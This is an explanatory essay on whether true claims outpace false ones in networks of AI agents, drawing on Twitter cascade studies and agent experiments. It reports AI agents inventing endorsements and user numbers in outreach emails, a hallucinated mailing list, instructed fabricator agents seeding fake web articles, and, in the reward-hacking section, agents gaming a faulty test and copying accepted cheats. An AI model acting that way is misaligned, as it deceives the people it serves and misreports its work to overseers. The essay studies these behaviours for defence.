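# Giving True Claims the Advantage over False Ones in Networks of AI Systems

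## What would it mean for truth to outrun falsehood, and for lying not to pay?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with memory and tools, that acts and exchanges messages on its own. A network of AI systems is a set of agents that can pass claims to one another by direct message, through shared memory, in a market, or through a web they all search. Some of those claims are false, and the agent that receives them often has no independent way to check. The practical questions are whether such a network can carry true claims further and faster than false ones, and whether its rules can make an agent lose more than it gains by deliberately lying.

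A small example comes from the AI Village, a project in which the research group AI Digest gives several agents a computer each, a group chat and a common goal. In 2025 four of them were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list for the event and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then hunted for the contacts for four days, although several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but got only the addresses of the agents and the help desk. In the project's timeline, AI Digest describes the list as a collective hallucination that had spread through the agents' memories.

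### Four kinds of network

The AI Village is a team of a few agents working on one task under one operator. Software companies now sell the same arrangement. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a coding tool in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel. Claims spread through a team in messages and stored notes, and the notes can make them seem more certain than they were. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent must condense its recent work into a memory file after 40 actions. After enough rounds, the file keeps a conclusion but not the doubts that went with it, and the agent starts its next session from that conclusion.

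Social networks of agents are larger and looser. The best known is Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026 and is modeled on the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and each has a public score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites the homepage's count of more than 2.8 million agents and notes that they also work as personal assistants or coding tools, so they can carry claims from Moltbook into other settings. Attention on the site is very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a count in which the top tenth of posts drew 96.64% of all upvotes. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Some of the activity there may not come from agents, since security flaws let humans pose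 as agents and publish fake posts, according to Founded (2026).

In marketplaces, agents search and trade for the people they represent, an arrangement that *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) expects to disrupt much of economic life. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents listed, haggled over and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 with no human stepping in. Most claims in a market concern the goods, and the seller's side usually knows more about a ten-year-old folding bike than the buyer's side does, so a false claim can cost the buyer money.

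In the last kind of network, the AI systems don't need to send each other messages. Assistants such as ChatGPT search the web to answer questions, and other AI systems write a good part of what they find. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. The share may be higher among pages that assistants cite. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran a detector over the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 for roughly a thousand questions, and it classed 42.7% of them as AI-generated. Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm, and most of their questions were of the "best restaurants" type that marketers write for; for the other questions, the figure was 27.5%. Grokipedia is a clearer example. It is an encyclopedia whose articles are generated by the AI of Elon Musk's company xAI (Fortune, 2025).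 By January 2026, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to cite it, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), and so were repeating claims written by another company's AI.

### Error, hallucination and lying

A false claim is an untrue statement, whether or not its source knows it is untrue. What anyone can do about a false claim depends a good deal on how the source came to make it.

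Sonnet made an honest error when it went looking for the mailing list. A teammate had told it that the list existed, and at first it had no evidence to the contrary. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "honest" when nobody has instructed it to favour a claim, and adds that such an agent may still accept a falsehood and publish it, becoming a source for others.

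o3, by contrast, made up the list, which people in the field call hallucination, and the invention served no evident purpose. Similarly, an agent in Project Deal that was arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. The supposed move had no bearing on the negotiation, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online.

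From here on, a lie means a false claim made by a source that has information against it and gains if others believe it. (In markets the usual word is fabrication.) The definition leaves out intention, which is hard to establish in a language model. It relies instead on what information the source had and what it stood to gain, and an outsider can sometimes find out both. Yu and colleagues describe a case that clearly fits the definition, in which paid services filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that does not exist.

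Other cases are mixed, because a claim can start as a lie and then spread mostly through honest error. During a project on global poverty, the agents of the AI Village offered charities a web page that checks who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. Kozobarich reports that the agents recast this reply as "social proof", wrote it into memory as something to mention in all future outreach, and eventually told prospects that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* shows some of the reasoning behind invented user numbers in the same emails, which gives their purpose as "to demonstrate relevance". An agent that wrote such a sentence with the rejection letter in view lied under the definition above, but an agent that later copied the endorsement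 from its notes made an honest error, possibly in the same words.

This is why incentives have a limited effect. A fine or a lost reputation deters a source that compares what it gains from a falsehood with what it gains from the truth. A harsher penalty would have done little about the mailing list, because o3 gained nothing from it. Penalties can still reduce honest error and hallucination indirectly, through the people who run the agent. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company is as liable for false summaries as it would be if it had hired human writers. The operator then has a reason to pay for a more accurate model or for a check before anything is published, which would make mistakes less frequent but not eliminate them.

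### Reach, speed and persistence

"Truth outruns falsehood" can mean several things, so it helps to measure them separately.

Reach is the share of agents that end up accepting a claim. Yu and colleagues count only honest agents, since agents instructed to promote the claim accept it by construction. Acceptance here means that an agent reports accepting the claim, which can be observed. Receiving the claim is not enough. For example, in the same weeks as the mailing-list hunt, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed its teammates a picture it had made for the story, and they ignored it completely.

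Speed is the number of rounds, or the amount of time, a claim takes to gain acceptance. Yu and colleagues measure it by the round in which an agent last switched to accepting the claim, so an agent that wavers counts as accepting late.

Persistence is the extent to which a claim stays accepted after its source stops promoting it. To measure persistence, an experimenter silences the source and leaves everything else alone, including the pages the source published and the memories of agents that heard the claim.

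A claim can lead on reach, speed or persistence and trail on another of the three, because they depend on different things. Reach depends mostly on how many agents hear the claim and how readily they accept it. Speed also depends on how long each agent waits before repeating it. Persistence depends more on storage, and on whether a correction ever reaches the same memories and search results. A wrong price can reach every member of a small team within one round and be forgotten by the next morning. Agents may come to believe in an invented product slowly, one search at a time, and still mention it in answers long after the company behind it has stopped paying.

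### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies the idea to agents. For a claim, it is the average number of other agents that each accepting agent leads to accept and repeat the claim. The claim spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose each agent that accepts a claim reaches ten others, and each of those accepts and repeats it with probability 0.08. The reproduction number is then 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. On average, ten believers bring in eight more, those eight bring in six or seven, and the claim eventually stops spreading. A claim that starts with one agent ends up with an average of five believers, including that agent (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5). If the probability is 0.12 instead, the reproduction number is 1.2, and a claim that starts with one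 agent gains an average of 38 new believers in the twentieth step alone, provided the network is large enough.

A number above 1 makes growth possible but does not guarantee it, a point Niu, Shu and Zhao stress in their model of a single false claim (*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, 2026). In the example with 0.12, the source persuades none of its ten contacts 28% of the time, and the claim eventually dies out in about two cases out of three. The number also falls as the claim spreads, because fewer agents are left to persuade. It starts at 1.2 and drops to 1 once a sixth of the network believes the claim. In the textbook epidemic model of a large population that mixes at random, such a claim, if it takes off, stops at about 31% of the agents.

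The two probabilities differ by only four percentage points. If the true claim has the 0.12 and the false one the 0.08, the true claim may reach almost a third of the network, while the false one reaches only a handful of agents. Swapping the probabilities reverses the outcome. The same gap matters much less away from the threshold. At 0.30 and 0.34, both claims are likely to take off, and the textbook model has them reaching 94% and 96% of the network. A slight preference for truth therefore makes much more difference in a network of sceptical agents than in a credulous one.

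Niu and colleagues break the reproduction number into parts that a designer could try to change. In the simplest version of their model it is a product:

R = b × s × a/(a + r)

Here b is the number of agents that one believer reaches before a correction stops it, s is the share of agents that do not already hold a correction, and a and r are the rates at which an agent that has received the claim adopts it or rejects it. With b = 10, s = 1 and a/(a + r) = 0.12, the result is 1.2, as in the example. It would fall to 0.8 if agents rejected the claim often enough to lower a/(a + r) to 0.08, if a third of the agents held the correction in advance, or if corrections arrived a third sooner, so that each believer reached fewer than seven others.

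The formula does not include time, so a claim with a higher reproduction number can still be behind when agents have to act. Suppose agents check a true claim before repeating it, which takes five rounds, and its reproduction number is 1.2. They repeat a false claim after one round, and its number is 1.1. By round 20, the true claim has gone through four steps and gained about two new believers in the latest one, while the false claim has gone through twenty steps and gained nearly seven in its latest. Anyone who had to act in that round would have met the false claim more often, even though the true claim would eventually reach 31% of the network and the false one 18%, if both took off and neither interfered with the other.

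### Two levers

The spread of false claims has to be compared with the spread of true ones, because a low reach for falsehoods proves little by itself. Agents that believe nothing stop false claims from spreading, but they stop true ones too. Even making agents equally less willing to repeat all claims can affect true and false ones differently. Suppose true claims have a reproduction number of 1.5 and false ones 1.2. If agents become a quarter less willing to repeat anything, the numbers fall to 1.125 and 0.9, and only the true claims keep spreading. If false claims start with the higher number, the same kind of reduction stops the true claims first.

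One approach is to change what agents pass on by changing whom they hear from, what they check before repeating a claim, what they keep in memory and how corrections reach them. It works on any false claim, whatever its origin, and it is the only one of the two approaches that would have helped much with the mailing list.

The other approach is to change the source's incentives. A lie stops being worthwhile at the break-even point, where the expected penalty equals what the source gains by lying instead of being honest. This requires someone who can detect false claims often enough, and a liar whom the penalty can reach. The first requirement is hard to meet because the operator of a network often cannot observe whether a claim is true.

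Limiting the spread of false claims also makes lying easier to deter. A seller who lies about a product earns less when fewer buyers believe the lie, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. Deterring lies does less to limit the spread of false claims, because a network whose agents never lied would still pass along their hallucinations and mistakes.

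## Does false news spread faster than true news among people?

The belief that false news spreads faster than true news comes largely from one study of people. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter (now X) from the site's start in 2006 to 2017. They concluded that false news went further, faster and deeper than true news on every kind of topic. Later work supports part of that conclusion but interprets it differently.

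### The Twitter study

Vosoughi and colleagues counted cascades, each made up of one original tweet that makes a claim and all the retweets that descend from it. Two people who tweet the same claim independently therefore start two cascades. The 126,000 "stories" in the paper's summary are cascades, and they carried only 2,448 distinct rumours: 1,699 false, 490 true and 259 mixed. "News" here means any claim made on Twitter, whether or not a journalist was involved.

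The researchers judged the truth of each rumour by the verdicts of six fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They put the verdicts on a five-point scale and counted the bottom two points as false, the middle one as mixed and the top two as true. Where two sites had checked the same rumour, their verdicts agreed 95 to 98% of the time, and no site called a rumour true that another called false. To find the cascades, the team searched Twitter's archive for replies that linked to a fact-check, went back to the tweet each reply answered, and collected other tweets with the same picture, link or text.

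The largest false cascade involved 46,895 users and the largest true one 1,649. The deepest false cascade had a chain of 24 successive retweets, and the deepest true one had 12. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Few true cascades got that far, so this often-repeated figure rests on a small number of cases.

Those are the extreme cases. The counts in the paper's supplement imply that 61% of false cascades and 75% of true ones were never retweeted. The gap between false and true cascades is as wide at the first retweet as at any later size.

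The accounts involved don't explain why false news spread faster. People who spread false rumours had fewer followers and tweeted less than people who spread true ones. After controlling for such traits of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a retweet were 70% higher for a false claim than for a true or mixed one.

The researchers suspected that false news spread faster because it was more novel. New information helps people make decisions, and sharing it shows that the sharer is well informed. To test this, the researchers took about 4,800 users who had retweeted a rumour and sampled some 25,000 tweets from the accounts those users followed, going back 60 days. They then used a topic model, which describes each text as a blend of topics, to measure how much the rumour differed from what the user had recently seen. False rumours differed more than true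 ones. Replies to false rumours also had more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumours had more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports a similar pattern in the wording of the rumours themselves, with more disgust, fear and surprise in the false ones.

This is a correlation. Vosoughi and colleagues did not vary a claim's novelty while holding its truth fixed, and they say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets.

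The researchers also checked whether bots (automated accounts) were responsible for the gap between true and false news. The main analysis left out the 13% of accounts that a detection program rated as probable bots. Putting those accounts back made true and false cascades larger by about the same proportion, so the researchers attributed the gap to humans. But in a robustness check with a stricter cut-off, which removed 27% of accounts, false cascades shrank more than true ones, and the widest gap between the two size distributions fell from 13 percentage points to 5. That cut-off probably removed many real people who tweet like bots, so I wouldn't reverse the conclusion on this evidence, but very bot-like accounts may have mattered more than the main result suggests.

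### Comparing cascades of equal size

A claim that reaches many people has to spread widely, deeply or both. False cascades might therefore be deeper simply because they are bigger. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this on the same Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). They compared true cascades only with false ones of the same size.

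To see what the matching does, suppose that every cascade, whether its claim is true or false, either involves 10 users and is 2 retweets deep or involves 1,000 users and is 8 retweets deep.

| | Small cascades | Large cascades | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 10 | 2.6 |
| False, all | 200 | 100 | 4.0 |
| False, matched to the true ones | 90 | 10 | 2.6 |

If cascades are not matched by size, false ones look much deeper than true ones, but only because a larger share of the false cascades are big. A false cascade is exactly as deep as a true one of the same size. If false claims really did travel in longer chains, so that their large cascades were 12 deep, the matched group would have an average depth of 3.0 and a gap would remain.

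In the real data, Juul and Ugander found no significant difference in depth, breadth or speed between true and false cascades of the same size. The method can detect differences where they exist, since cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news articles still differed in shape after the same matching.

Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* gives the intuition for why a more contagious claim should produce bigger cascades of the same shape. In a standard epidemic model, at each step someone who has the claim either passes it to someone new or loses interest. A claim can reach four people in a chain, or the first person can pass it directly to the other three. Both patterns take three transmissions and four losses of interest, so making the claim more contagious changes how likely a cascade is to end at four people but doesn't favour the chain over the other pattern.

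The Twitter data therefore look as if true and false claims spread by the same process, with a higher reproduction number for false claims. The difference in reproduction number need not be dramatic to produce much larger cascades. If a true claim has a reproduction number of 0.5 and a false one has 0.85, which is 70% higher, the average cascade is two people for the true claim and almost seven for the false one.

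In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argues that restraining accounts with huge followings, or flagging stories that have come through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news equally. So a remedy has to make people less willing to repeat false claims in particular.

Results about the shape of cascades are less reliable than results about their size, which only require counting. Twitter credits each retweet to the original poster, so Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer who had retweeted whom from the timing and from lists of followers. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that errors in such reconstructions become more likely as cascades grow. These errors could also hide a real difference in shape, so Juul and Ugander's failure to find one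 does not prove that none exists.

### Which claims get counted

Matching on size does not correct for how the claims were selected. The data included a true claim only if a fact-checker had thought it worth checking, usually because it was important or disputed, so football results and routine news were mostly absent. The 490 true rumours are therefore an unrepresentative sample of true information, and the bias could run in either direction.

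To address this problem, Vosoughi and colleagues built a second sample of 169 rumours that none of the six fact-checking sites had investigated. Three students judged whether the rumours were true. False rumours again spread further, with the largest false cascade reaching 1,565 users and the largest true one reaching 128. This answers the concern about which rumours fact-checkers choose to investigate, but a rumour-detection program selected the candidates, and true rumours are still not typical of true statements.

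The result can reverse with other samples. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) covers 15,256 tweets that volunteers chose to check in a pilot of crowd-written notes. Misleading tweets got about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after allowing for differences between the accounts. Few Twitter users could see the notes at the time, so the notes can hardly have caused this. The volunteers tended to pick tweets from accounts with many followers, whereas professional fact-checkers more often pick rumours from less influential accounts. The volunteers also marked only 872 tweets as not misleading, and people probably defend a tweet mainly when it is already prominent. The study shows how much the answer depends on who chooses the claims, but I don't think it shows that true news generally spreads more on Twitter. An earlier study of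 about 4,000 rumours on Facebook also found that true rumours got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues mention it in a note, but discount it as small and too early to catch the rise of false news after 2013.

"False" may also be too coarse a category. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that misleading posts spread more when they are easy to believe and less when readers consider them harmful. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) used about 2 million tweets on 123 stories to measure how often a story comes back after its first burst of attention. Stories of unclear truth returned most often, and ambiguity predicted a return better than falsehood did, but the two together explained only a small part of the variation.

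### Tests on other platforms

The broadest recent test rated the quality of news sites instead of using fact-checked claims. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected every post that linked to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than 10 million posts. They rated the sites using the combined judgement of fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compared posts by the same user to remove the effect of having more followers. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares. Pooled across platforms, links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the highest-quality ones. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted so much more of it.

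Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization that measures misinformation on six platforms in Europe, reports much larger numbers. Its *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) describes a "misinformation premium", in which accounts that repeatedly share misinformation get more engagement per post per 1,000 followers than credible accounts do. A later report, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, puts the premium on X at about 10 times, up from 4, and finds a significant premium on every platform except LinkedIn. But this measure compares different accounts, and a small account with devoted followers will get more engagement per follower than a large newspaper even if both post the truth. We can therefore learn little from the tenfold figure about how much falsehood itself adds. The 7% is a cleaner estimate, although it concerns the quality of a site rather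 than the truth of a particular article.

Part of false news's advantage may come from the platform. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system that X published in 2023 and ran simulations with tweets from the 2024 US election. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a tweet in various ways, multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight, and adds the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. A tweet with a 2% chance of a reply therefore scored 0.27, the same as a tweet with no chance of a reply but a 12% chance of a retweet and a 30% chance of a like. Such a rule suits content that people pass on without much thought. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility ones.

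In these simulations, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. Holding back the boost until the system predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap. Ranking can't be the whole cause, though. Mosleh and colleagues found the same preference for low-quality links on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement, and on X the gap in views was only a fifth as large as the gap in engagement. Readers probably have a mild preference for such links, and some ranking systems add to it.

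None of these newer studies timed individual claims, so they don't retest the sixfold difference in speed. They do support the weaker conclusion that people react somewhat more readily to unreliable news than to reliable news when the same person posts both.

### From people to AI agents

The lesson about sampling also applies to AI agents. An experimenter who gives agents obvious falsehoods and plain truths may get the opposite result from one who gives them plausible falsehoods and surprising truths.

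The causes that apply to people may not apply to AI agents. An agent can compare a claim with recent experience only if its context or memory holds some. It has no friends to impress, though a site like Moltbook gives it a public score, and a model trained on human writing may imitate people who share things out of disgust or surprise. The finding about bots also transfers poorly, because the bots of those years were not language models weighing whether to believe a claim. Other causes are specific to agents, such as their operators' instructions, what their models learned in training, and notes that keep a conclusion but leave out the doubts about it.

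*MOSAIC* (2025) simulated a social network of language-model agents and found that true news drew more engagement than false news, even without any fact-checking. It suggests two reasons: the agents may pass over claims they have little confidence in, and the models' developers had trained them to be safe and helpful. The first reason applies only when the model has some grounds for doubt, so it would offer little protection against a plausible false claim about something newer than the model's training, such as the invented wristband.

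## How far do false claims travel among AI agents?

Yu and colleagues ran an experiment on claims like the one about the invented wristband. They gave small groups of agents a simulated web to search, told one agent in each group to promote a claim about something that does not exist, and counted how many of the others came to accept it.

### One fabricator and five honest agents

In the main experiment, each group had six agents, all running the same language model. One, the fabricator, was instructed to accept the claim, argue for it and never change its mind. The other five were not instructed to favour or oppose it. Agents sent messages along fixed links, and the researchers tried three layouts: links between every pair, a branching tree with the fabricator at the top, and two communities with the fabricator inside one of them. Every agent also kept a private memory and could search the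 whole simulated web, regardless of its position in the layout.

Each of the 540 claims placed an invented thing in a larger set. One was that the pop group IVE has a seventh member named Sohwa, and another was that Amazon has an internal division called Project Bindweed. The researchers searched for each invented thing to confirm that it did not exist, and stocked the web with 1,618 real pages on related topics, none of which mentioned it. The claims covered eight subjects and ranged from highly plausible (a new product from a company that makes such products) to impossible (a largest prime number).

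The fabricator first posted a message and an article. Ten rounds followed, each with four steps.

1. Search: each agent searches the web, using the claim itself as the query, and sees excerpts from the top three pages.
2. Speak: it weighs those excerpts, its neighbours' latest messages and its own memory. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or declares itself uncertain, and gives a reason in at most 30 words.
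3. Update memory: it rewrites a private note of up to 300 words, which it will read in the next round.
4. Publish: the fabricator posts another supporting article, and so does any honest agent that has just accepted the claim.

From the next round, these articles can turn up in any agent's search. In a group running on Claude Sonnet 5, the fabricator wrote that Amazon had set up Project Bindweed around 2022 to bring together its drone-delivery research, and cited a real figure for Amazon's spending that year as support. In round 1, an honest agent found the article alongside two real pages about Amazon. It noticed that only one source named the project and stayed uncertain. In round 2, its search returned a second article about Bindweed with an almost identical opening sentence. The agent said that "two independent sources" now confirmed the project, accepted the claim and published a third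 article, in which it wrote that the evidence had grown substantially.

The agent was right to want corroboration, but it counted articles without checking where they came from, and everything about Bindweed on that web traced back to one fabricator. Something similar happened in a group running on GPT-5.5, with a claim about an invented Xiaomi wristband. By round 2, agents had written all three pages that one honest agent saw, and the real pages about other Xiaomi bands no longer appeared in its results.

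### How many agents accepted the claims

When the researchers asked each model about the claims without messages or search results, it accepted between 0 and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% (Claude Opus 5 in two communities) and 96.0% (Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with every pair of agents linked). The table gives the results for the fully linked groups. Its last column comes from a separate run on 100 of the claims, in which the fabricator always ran on the small model Qwen3-8B.

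| Honest agents' model | Asked directly | Fabricator on the same model | Fabricator on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 84.4% | (same model) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
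| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model with broader knowledge has more ways to fit an invented claim into what it knows. Stronger models may also be more persuasive fabricators, as the last column suggests. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 47% of the claims when another Opus 5 promoted them but only 10% when the small Qwen model did. The two columns use different numbers of claims, so gaps of a few points mean little, but this gap is 37 points.

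Usually either all the honest agents in a group accepted the claim or almost none did, as one would expect of agents that share a model and read much the same pages. With Claude Sonnet 5, all five honest agents accepted the claim in 32.5% of cases. Average acceptance was 34.0%, so only about 2% of the agents in the remaining groups can have accepted it.

Plausibility mattered less than one might hope. Across the four Qwen models, agents accepted 97.8% of the highly plausible claims and 82.4% of the impossible ones. They accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce, where new products appear all the time, and 72.4% of those about mathematics. But the figure for impossible claims probably overstates how much nonsense the agents believed, because some of these claims take the form of reports. One says that a 2024 paper identified a largest prime number, and an agent could accept that someone wrote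 such a paper without accepting its conclusion. (In the case that Yu and colleagues describe, a Gemini agent rejected the claim and cited Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.)

For most models, final acceptance was similar across the three network layouts, which differed mainly in how quickly agents settled. Among Qwen groups in which any agent switched to accepting the claim after round 1, the last switch came on average in round 3.7 when the network had two communities and in round 5.1 when every pair of agents was linked. Agents with more neighbours may hear more conflicting messages and take longer to settle.

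### Broadcast or contagion?

Most of the effect in these figures came from the shared web rather than from agents passing the claim to one another. Yu and colleagues switched the channels on and off for Qwen3-8B. With web search alone, acceptance was 85.0%, about the same as with all channels on. Conversation alone gave 27.5%, and memory alone 6.6%. In a further test with no interaction, acceptance was 88.1% when one of ten search results was a fabricated article.

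Honest agents did little to spread false claims by republishing them. When the researchers stopped honest agents from publishing, acceptance of false claims fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%. Adding fabricators also made little difference, with five of them raising acceptance among five honest agents to 88.5%. The first article had already reached everyone who searched. In terms of the reproduction number, one believer can reach the whole network through a searchable web, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how readily each agent accepts what it finds.

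Republication may matter more for cautious models like those in the Bindweed and wristband cases, where the agents waited for a second source. But the researchers ran this test only on Qwen3-8B, and a fabricator that posts every round can supply the second source itself.

The experiment made the search easy for the fabricator, because the query repeated the claim and no other page mentioned the invented thing. Any invented name also starts with no competing pages on the real web, which is presumably why the wristband promotion worked.

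Accepting a claim also affected what agents later recommended. For 260 of the claims, the researchers then asked each honest agent to recommend three items from the relevant set, such as three wristbands to buy. The invented item appeared in 15% of the answers from Claude Opus 5 and 76% of those from Qwen3-32B. Letting the agents search again before answering reduced these figures only slightly, to 13% and 73%.

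### After the fabricator leaves

Yu and colleagues tested whether false claims persist without their source by silencing the fabricator in round 5, in groups of agents running on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. At every level of plausibility, acceptance in round 10 was within 0.8 percentage points of its round 5 level. A fabricator that stayed active gained at most another 2.6 points.

Stored articles are one reason a claim can last, but agents can also keep one another convinced. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small language models how many of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked whether they accepted it too. The models needed more endorsing peers to accept less plausible forecasts. In simulated networks of 30 such agents, the researchers added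 permanent believers until the network accepted a forecast and then withdrew them. The whole network still accepted the forecast. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a forecast and to maintain it was greatest for implausible forecasts, so a claim that is hard to plant may still be hard to remove.

Yu and colleagues tried four defences on Qwen3-8B groups in which the fabricator left in round 5. Without any defence, acceptance ended at 84.4%.

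- A reminder to judge independently and to assess information before relying on it, present from the start, lowered it to 79.7%.
- Labelling the original background pages as official, also from the start, lowered it to 83.4%. Those pages did not mention the invented thing, so the label gave agents no reason to doubt it.
- One article refuting the claim, added to the web after round 5, lowered it to 57.1%.
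- A notice from the platform to every honest agent, sent at the same point, lowered it to 27.8%.

Agents had to search for the refutation, which competed with articles supporting the claim, whereas the notice came with their messages. The notice gave no evidence and stated only that a review had found the claim false. Agents that had believed an unsupported article apparently also believed an unsupported correction, so it is important that the platform is right. Both corrections also require someone to know which claims are false.

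### Errors that return through generated articles

Honest agents in the main experiment published only claims they accepted. Writers on the real web often repeat claims they do not accept, by reporting that others make them. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) measured what happens to errors when AI writers do this and later writers use their articles as material.

Liu took twelve facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. In one false version, for example, a NASA science briefing took place in Houston instead of Washington. In each round, two AI writers received twelve texts and turned them into short articles for a general audience. Six of the texts gave the false version of a fact and two gave the true one. From the third round on, two of the other four texts were either the writers' own articles from the previous round or outside material of the same length.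 Four models did the writing, and each of these two setups produced 96 articles in the fifth and final round.

The complete false claim appeared in 85 of those articles when the writers received only outside material and in 92 when their own articles came back to them, a rise of 7.3 percentage points. But the number that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, a drop of 8.3 points. For the NASA briefing, all eight final articles in the group whose work came back gave Houston as a location without rejecting it, and none endorsed it. One stated that "most community posts" placed the event there, which is cautious and accurate but still passes the complete false claim to the next writer.

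The effect is small and varied by model. Kimi-K2.6 accounted for six of the seven additional articles containing the error and for most of the fall in endorsement, while the DeepSeek model endorsed the false version more often when its articles came back. A second AI annotator counted fewer errors overall but found changes in the same directions.

Liu also tried replacing the false detail in returning articles with vague wording, so that posts placed the briefing "in one location". The next writers included the error about as often as before (36 of 48 articles, compared with 35 without the edit), because the outside texts still contained it. The test was limited because fewer than half of the returning articles qualified for an edit. Still, it suggests that removing errors from AI-written pages does little while the source texts containing them still circulate.

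### Cheating in agent swarms

Agents also copy what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if, for instance, its code simply returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

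Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

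Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. Warnings in the team chat worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

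In these experiments, agents spread a behavior rather than a belief. An agent can copy a cheat without believing anything false, because the code does pass the faulty test and still works when labeled "rejected". The figures of 44% and 2% therefore don't directly measure how far a false claim would travel. They do resemble Liu's result in that marking something as wrong while leaving it in full view lets others reuse it.

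Whether agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat also depended on the model and on memory. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%.

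### Would a true claim have spread just as well?

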